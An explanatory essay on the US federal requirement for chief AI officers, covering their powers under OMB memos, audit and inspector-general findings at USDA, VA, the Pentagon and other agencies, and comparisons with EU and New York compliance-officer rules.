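Far more organisations use AI than train frontier models, so a law requiring AI risk officers at deployers would cover organisations as different as hospitals, banks and government departments. The US government already has such a rule for its own agencies, which have had to name a chief AI officer since 2024. Auditors have since examined several of these agencies. Most large agencies named someone and published the required plans, but inspectors at two big departments found staff using AI without adequate checks.

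### The officer's powers

The requirement began with an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the White House, put it into effect in March 2024. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* gave each agency 60 days to designate an officer.

The Trump administration replaced that memo in April 2025 but kept the officers. Under OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the officer advises the head of the agency, maintains an inventory of its AI uses and oversees compliance with rules on risk. Large agencies must also have an AI governance board chaired by the deputy head, with the officer as vice-chair.

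The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and assess its likely effects before using it, then monitor how it performs. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these safeguards in place for existing systems, and had to stop using any that did not comply.

The officer has some power over these decisions. The officer can at any time overrule a manager's decision that a system is not high-impact, and the safeguards then apply. The officer can also waive a safeguard if it would make people less safe overall or seriously obstruct the agency's work. A waiver granted under pressure would leave a record, because the officer must justify each waiver in writing and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must normally publish a summary.

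The officer can do more than a data protection officer but less than a general counsel who must approve every share trade, because the memo does not require the officer to approve each high-impact use. It directs agencies to let officials accept risks "at the lowest appropriate level", and encourages agencies to choose officials who are accountable for what the system is supposed to achieve.

The officer also has to promote AI. A White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk described the officers' new role as "change agents and AI advocates". The 2024 memo had also combined promotion with risk management, so the change was partly one of emphasis. The GDPR's rule on conflicts of interest would probably stop a data protection officer from doing both jobs. Critics of bank risk officers similarly worried about experts who see their job as helping the business do more.

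### Second jobs and small budgets

Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, searched for the AI officers of 266 federal agencies in October 2024 and found 80, including those at 33 of the 35 largest agencies. Seventy-one of the 80 already had another senior job, most often chief information officer. Only the Justice Department had brought in someone from outside government.

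Some officers told the researchers that giving the role to an existing executive was sensible, because that person already knew the agency's systems and could meet a tight deadline. But officers at larger agencies, who also had to answer questions from Congress and the press, saw advantages in a full-time post. One interviewee thought the council where the officers meet had too little knowledge of AI.

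Few agencies had much money for the job. About two thirds did not specifically ask Congress for AI funding for 2025. The others, excluding the Defense Department, requested an average of $270,000 for the officer's staff and operations, which might pay for one or two people.

Many of the original officers have since left. GovCIO Media & Research's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, updated in October 2026, covers 25 agencies. It lists the officer as unknown at six, including the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security, and an acting officer at seven others. The list relies partly on LinkedIn profiles, so some of the six may have an officer whom outsiders can't identify. Agencies must tell OMB within 30 days when the post becomes vacant, but the memo doesn't require them to tell the public.

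### Better paperwork

Agencies published more after the officers arrived. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that five agencies had complete AI inventories for 2022 and 15 had incomplete or inaccurate ones. Only 5 of 40 agencies had published the AI plans that a 2019 executive order required. By October 2024, according to Wang and colleagues, 30 of the 35 largest agencies had published either a compliance plan or a statement that they did not use AI.

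The officers may not be the reason for the difference, because OMB had also given agencies a template and standard web addresses, the White House was paying much closer attention, and the two groups of agencies were not the same. A plan can also leave out the hard parts. Of the 42 agencies that published full plans, 60% said they were developing guidance on generative AI, but only 21% explained how their safeguards would work in practice.

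Some agencies still did not do the paperwork properly. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration published its first AI inventory in March 2026, although the government had been developing the requirement since 2020. Officials could not explain why the agency had missed the earlier inventories, because staff had left and nobody had kept adequate records. GAO also told the tax agency, the IRS, to improve its checks on inventory entries.

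The Department of Agriculture shows how far an agency can get by doing the easy things first. The table gives the results of an inspection of its compliance with the 2025 memo, from USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026). (An OIG, or office of inspector general, is a department's own independent watchdog.)

| Requirement | Met? |
|---|---|
| Appoint a chief AI officer | Yes |
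| Write a compliance plan | Yes |
| Publish an AI strategy | Yes |
| Publish an inventory of AI uses every year | Yes |
| Update existing policies to cover AI | No |
| Write a policy on generative AI | No |
| Put safeguards on high-impact AI | No |

The inspectors chose eight AI uses that might be high-impact and asked how the department had classified them. The department had not carried out or documented the necessary reviews. The inspectors also found that 73 of the department's 82 operational AI uses had started without the security authorisation that all its computer systems need. They could not confirm that the list of 82 was complete, because the department relied on staff to report their own projects once a year.

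The department had had a chief AI officer since 2023, who was also its chief data officer. He was not the only person responsible, since the inspectors criticised the chief information officer's department. They blamed the failures on a decision to put AI adoption ahead of controls.

As a remedy, the department proposed that anyone buying computer systems complete a checklist showing whether the purchase involves AI and whether someone has assessed its impact. The chief AI officer or a delegate would then approve or reject the purchase, a power similar to the general counsel's over share trades. The department planned to introduce this process by the end of June 2026.

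### Chat tools in veterans' hospitals

If an agency mislabels a high-impact AI system, nobody applies the safeguards meant for such systems. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large hospital system, lets its staff use two general-purpose chat tools with patients' information. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) looked at 135 prompts that staff had shared with each other and classed 79 as clinical. Most of the 79 were for writing clinical notes.

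VA had labelled another tool, which listens to appointments and drafts the notes, as high-impact. It had not given the chat tools that label, so the safeguards did not apply to them even when staff used them for much the same task. The department's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. The inspectors disagreed, because a search engine finds existing pages while a chat tool writes new text that may be wrong. They cited a study that found a 1.5% rate of invented content in AI-written clinical notes. The study judged that 44% of the inventions could have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

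The AI leaders had also introduced the tools without coordinating with the department's patient safety centre. The centre's AI specialist had tried to get involved, but reported only one meeting with the hospital system's digital health office. The inspectors found no mention of AI in the system for reporting medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 reports a year. It seems more likely that staff had no good way to record AI's part in an error than that AI never contributed to one.

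One AI leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". That was a fair reading of the 2025 memo, which also tells agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy. But the memo requires safeguards in proportion to the risk too, and the inspectors thought VA had neglected that requirement.

The inspectors did not report that the tools had harmed anyone, and they praised the expertise of the two small teams in charge of AI. But the department brought in the patient safety centre only after the inspectors warned it in January 2026. It then gave the centre a seat on an AI committee and made plans to record AI-related errors. It expects to finish the remaining work by April 2027. As with METR's reviews of Anthropic, outsiders noticed a problem that the people in charge had not dealt with.

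### What agencies stopped using

The April 2026 deadline offers the best chance to see a change in conduct, because agencies had to stop using any high-impact system that lacked the safeguards. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

Agencies stopped running several AI systems. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the standards. VA reported on the safeguards for 90 high-impact systems and either retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage of development. These actions are better evidence than a published plan, but the deadline may have contributed more than the officers did. Nobody can separate their effects, because every agency had to meet the deadline and name an officer.

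Other agencies reclassified their systems instead. The Department of Energy decided that its two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, were not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These decisions may have been correct, since an office assistant is not obviously dangerous. But they also removed the duty to apply the safeguards, so agencies have a reason to prefer the lower classification.

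Federal agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, including 445 that were high-impact, according to Government Executive (2026). Another 110 belonged to categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact, but the agencies decided they were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Many agencies argued that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier rules at the White House, said this can be very hard to determine because most such systems inform a person who then decides. She would prefer to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all.

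A chief AI officer could overrule any of these 110 decisions. FedScoop found hardly any waivers, but an agency doesn't need a waiver for a system it has moved to a lower label. A low waiver count could therefore make officers look stricter than they are. A regulator would learn more by checking a random sample of systems with the lower label to see whether the label is correct.

Five departments had neither answered FedScoop nor posted an updated inventory: Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services. Homeland Security had a chief AI officer at the time, who was also its chief information officer. The department uses an app that identifies people from photographs its agents take. It had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, though one expert pointed out it had known about the deadline for a year. Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance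 with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* reports an earlier audit's warning that appointing an officer and writing guidance were not enough to ensure responsible use.

### Rank and staff at the Pentagon

The Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer has far more money than other agencies' officers, having requested $435 million for 2025, but the post has lost rank. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, the officer used to report directly to the deputy secretary, the department's second most senior official. Since August 2025 the officer has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, who is one level lower and whose own job is to develop new technology.

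A large budget did not produce a large oversight team either. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The department reported 378 AI uses that month, so each of the three staff would have had about 126 to follow. Other parts of the department do much of the practical work, but someone still has to check that they do it. GAO recommended that the officer address the staffing problem.

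This case shows that an organisation can keep the title and the budget while weakening the parts of the job that matter for oversight. A law that specified only a minimum budget would not have prevented this. The case does not show that the lower rank made military AI less safe.

### Stronger officers for platforms and computer security

The EU's Digital Services Act protects the officers it requires much better than OMB's memo does. Article 41 covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must have a compliance function that is independent of its operations and has enough authority and resources. The head must be a senior manager who reports directly to the board, and the company cannot remove them without the board's prior approval. An outside auditor also checks the company's compliance with the Act every year.

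The social network X had been under these rules for more than two years when the European Commission fined it €120 million in December 2025. The Commission found that X had deceived users with its paid blue checkmarks, kept an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructed researchers who wanted public data. So having to maintain an independent compliance function did not prevent the violations. But we can't tell from the fine whether X's compliance officers were weak, or whether they objected and were overruled. Board approval is also a weaker safeguard where one owner controls the company.

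New York has had a similar rule for computer security since 2017. Banks, insurers and other financial firms that the state licenses must designate a chief information security officer, who reports to the board in writing at least once a year. Since 2024 the officer and the firm's most senior executive have both had to sign its annual compliance statement, so the executive can't plausibly leave computer security entirely to someone else.

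The number of reported data breaches would be a poor test of New York's officer rule, as it is of the GDPR's, because New York's regulation also requires firms to report serious incidents within 72 hours, test their security and adopt other protections. A better test would be to have outside specialists try to break into a random sample of firms before and after they appointed an officer.

### Small organisations

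Most deployers are too small to need a full-time AI risk officer. Some of the officers Wang and colleagues interviewed said the same of small agencies, and 173 smaller agencies and bureaus relied on a parent organisation's compliance plan. Australia seems to be reaching the same conclusion even for larger bodies. It has ordered its departments to appoint chief AI officers, but iTnews reported in *Federal chief AI officer roles set to go to existing APS staffers* that most of the posts looked likely to go to people who already had senior jobs.

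A small company would probably add the title to an existing manager's job or hire an outside officer, as many companies do with data protection. An outside officer could have little time for each AI system. If the officer works 1,600 hours a year and has 20 clients, each client gets an average of 80 hours. For a client with ten AI systems, that is eight hours a year per system, including time for training staff and dealing with any incidents.

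Unlike a part-time manager, a shared officer could use what they learn at one company to help others. Small companies often buy the same products, so an officer with 20 clients who finds a fault in one client's recruitment tool could warn the other 19, unless confidentiality terms prevent it.

New York's security rule suggests how a law might handle this. It exempts the smallest firms from designating an officer. Other firms can use an outside provider but remain responsible for complying. They must also have a senior employee oversee the provider, and that person therefore needs to know enough to ask it questions.

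A size threshold alone would fit AI badly, though. NASA reported 425 AI uses for 2025 and classed only one as high-impact, while a clinic with ten staff might rely on a single system to read scans. A law could instead require an officer wherever an organisation uses high-impact AI, much as the GDPR's duty to appoint an officer depends on what an organisation does with data. The clinic's shared officer could then spend most of the 80 hours on the system that might injure someone. But the organisation would usually decide for itself whether a system was high-impact, and a small one would have a strong reason to decide it wasn't if it would otherwise have to pay for an officer.
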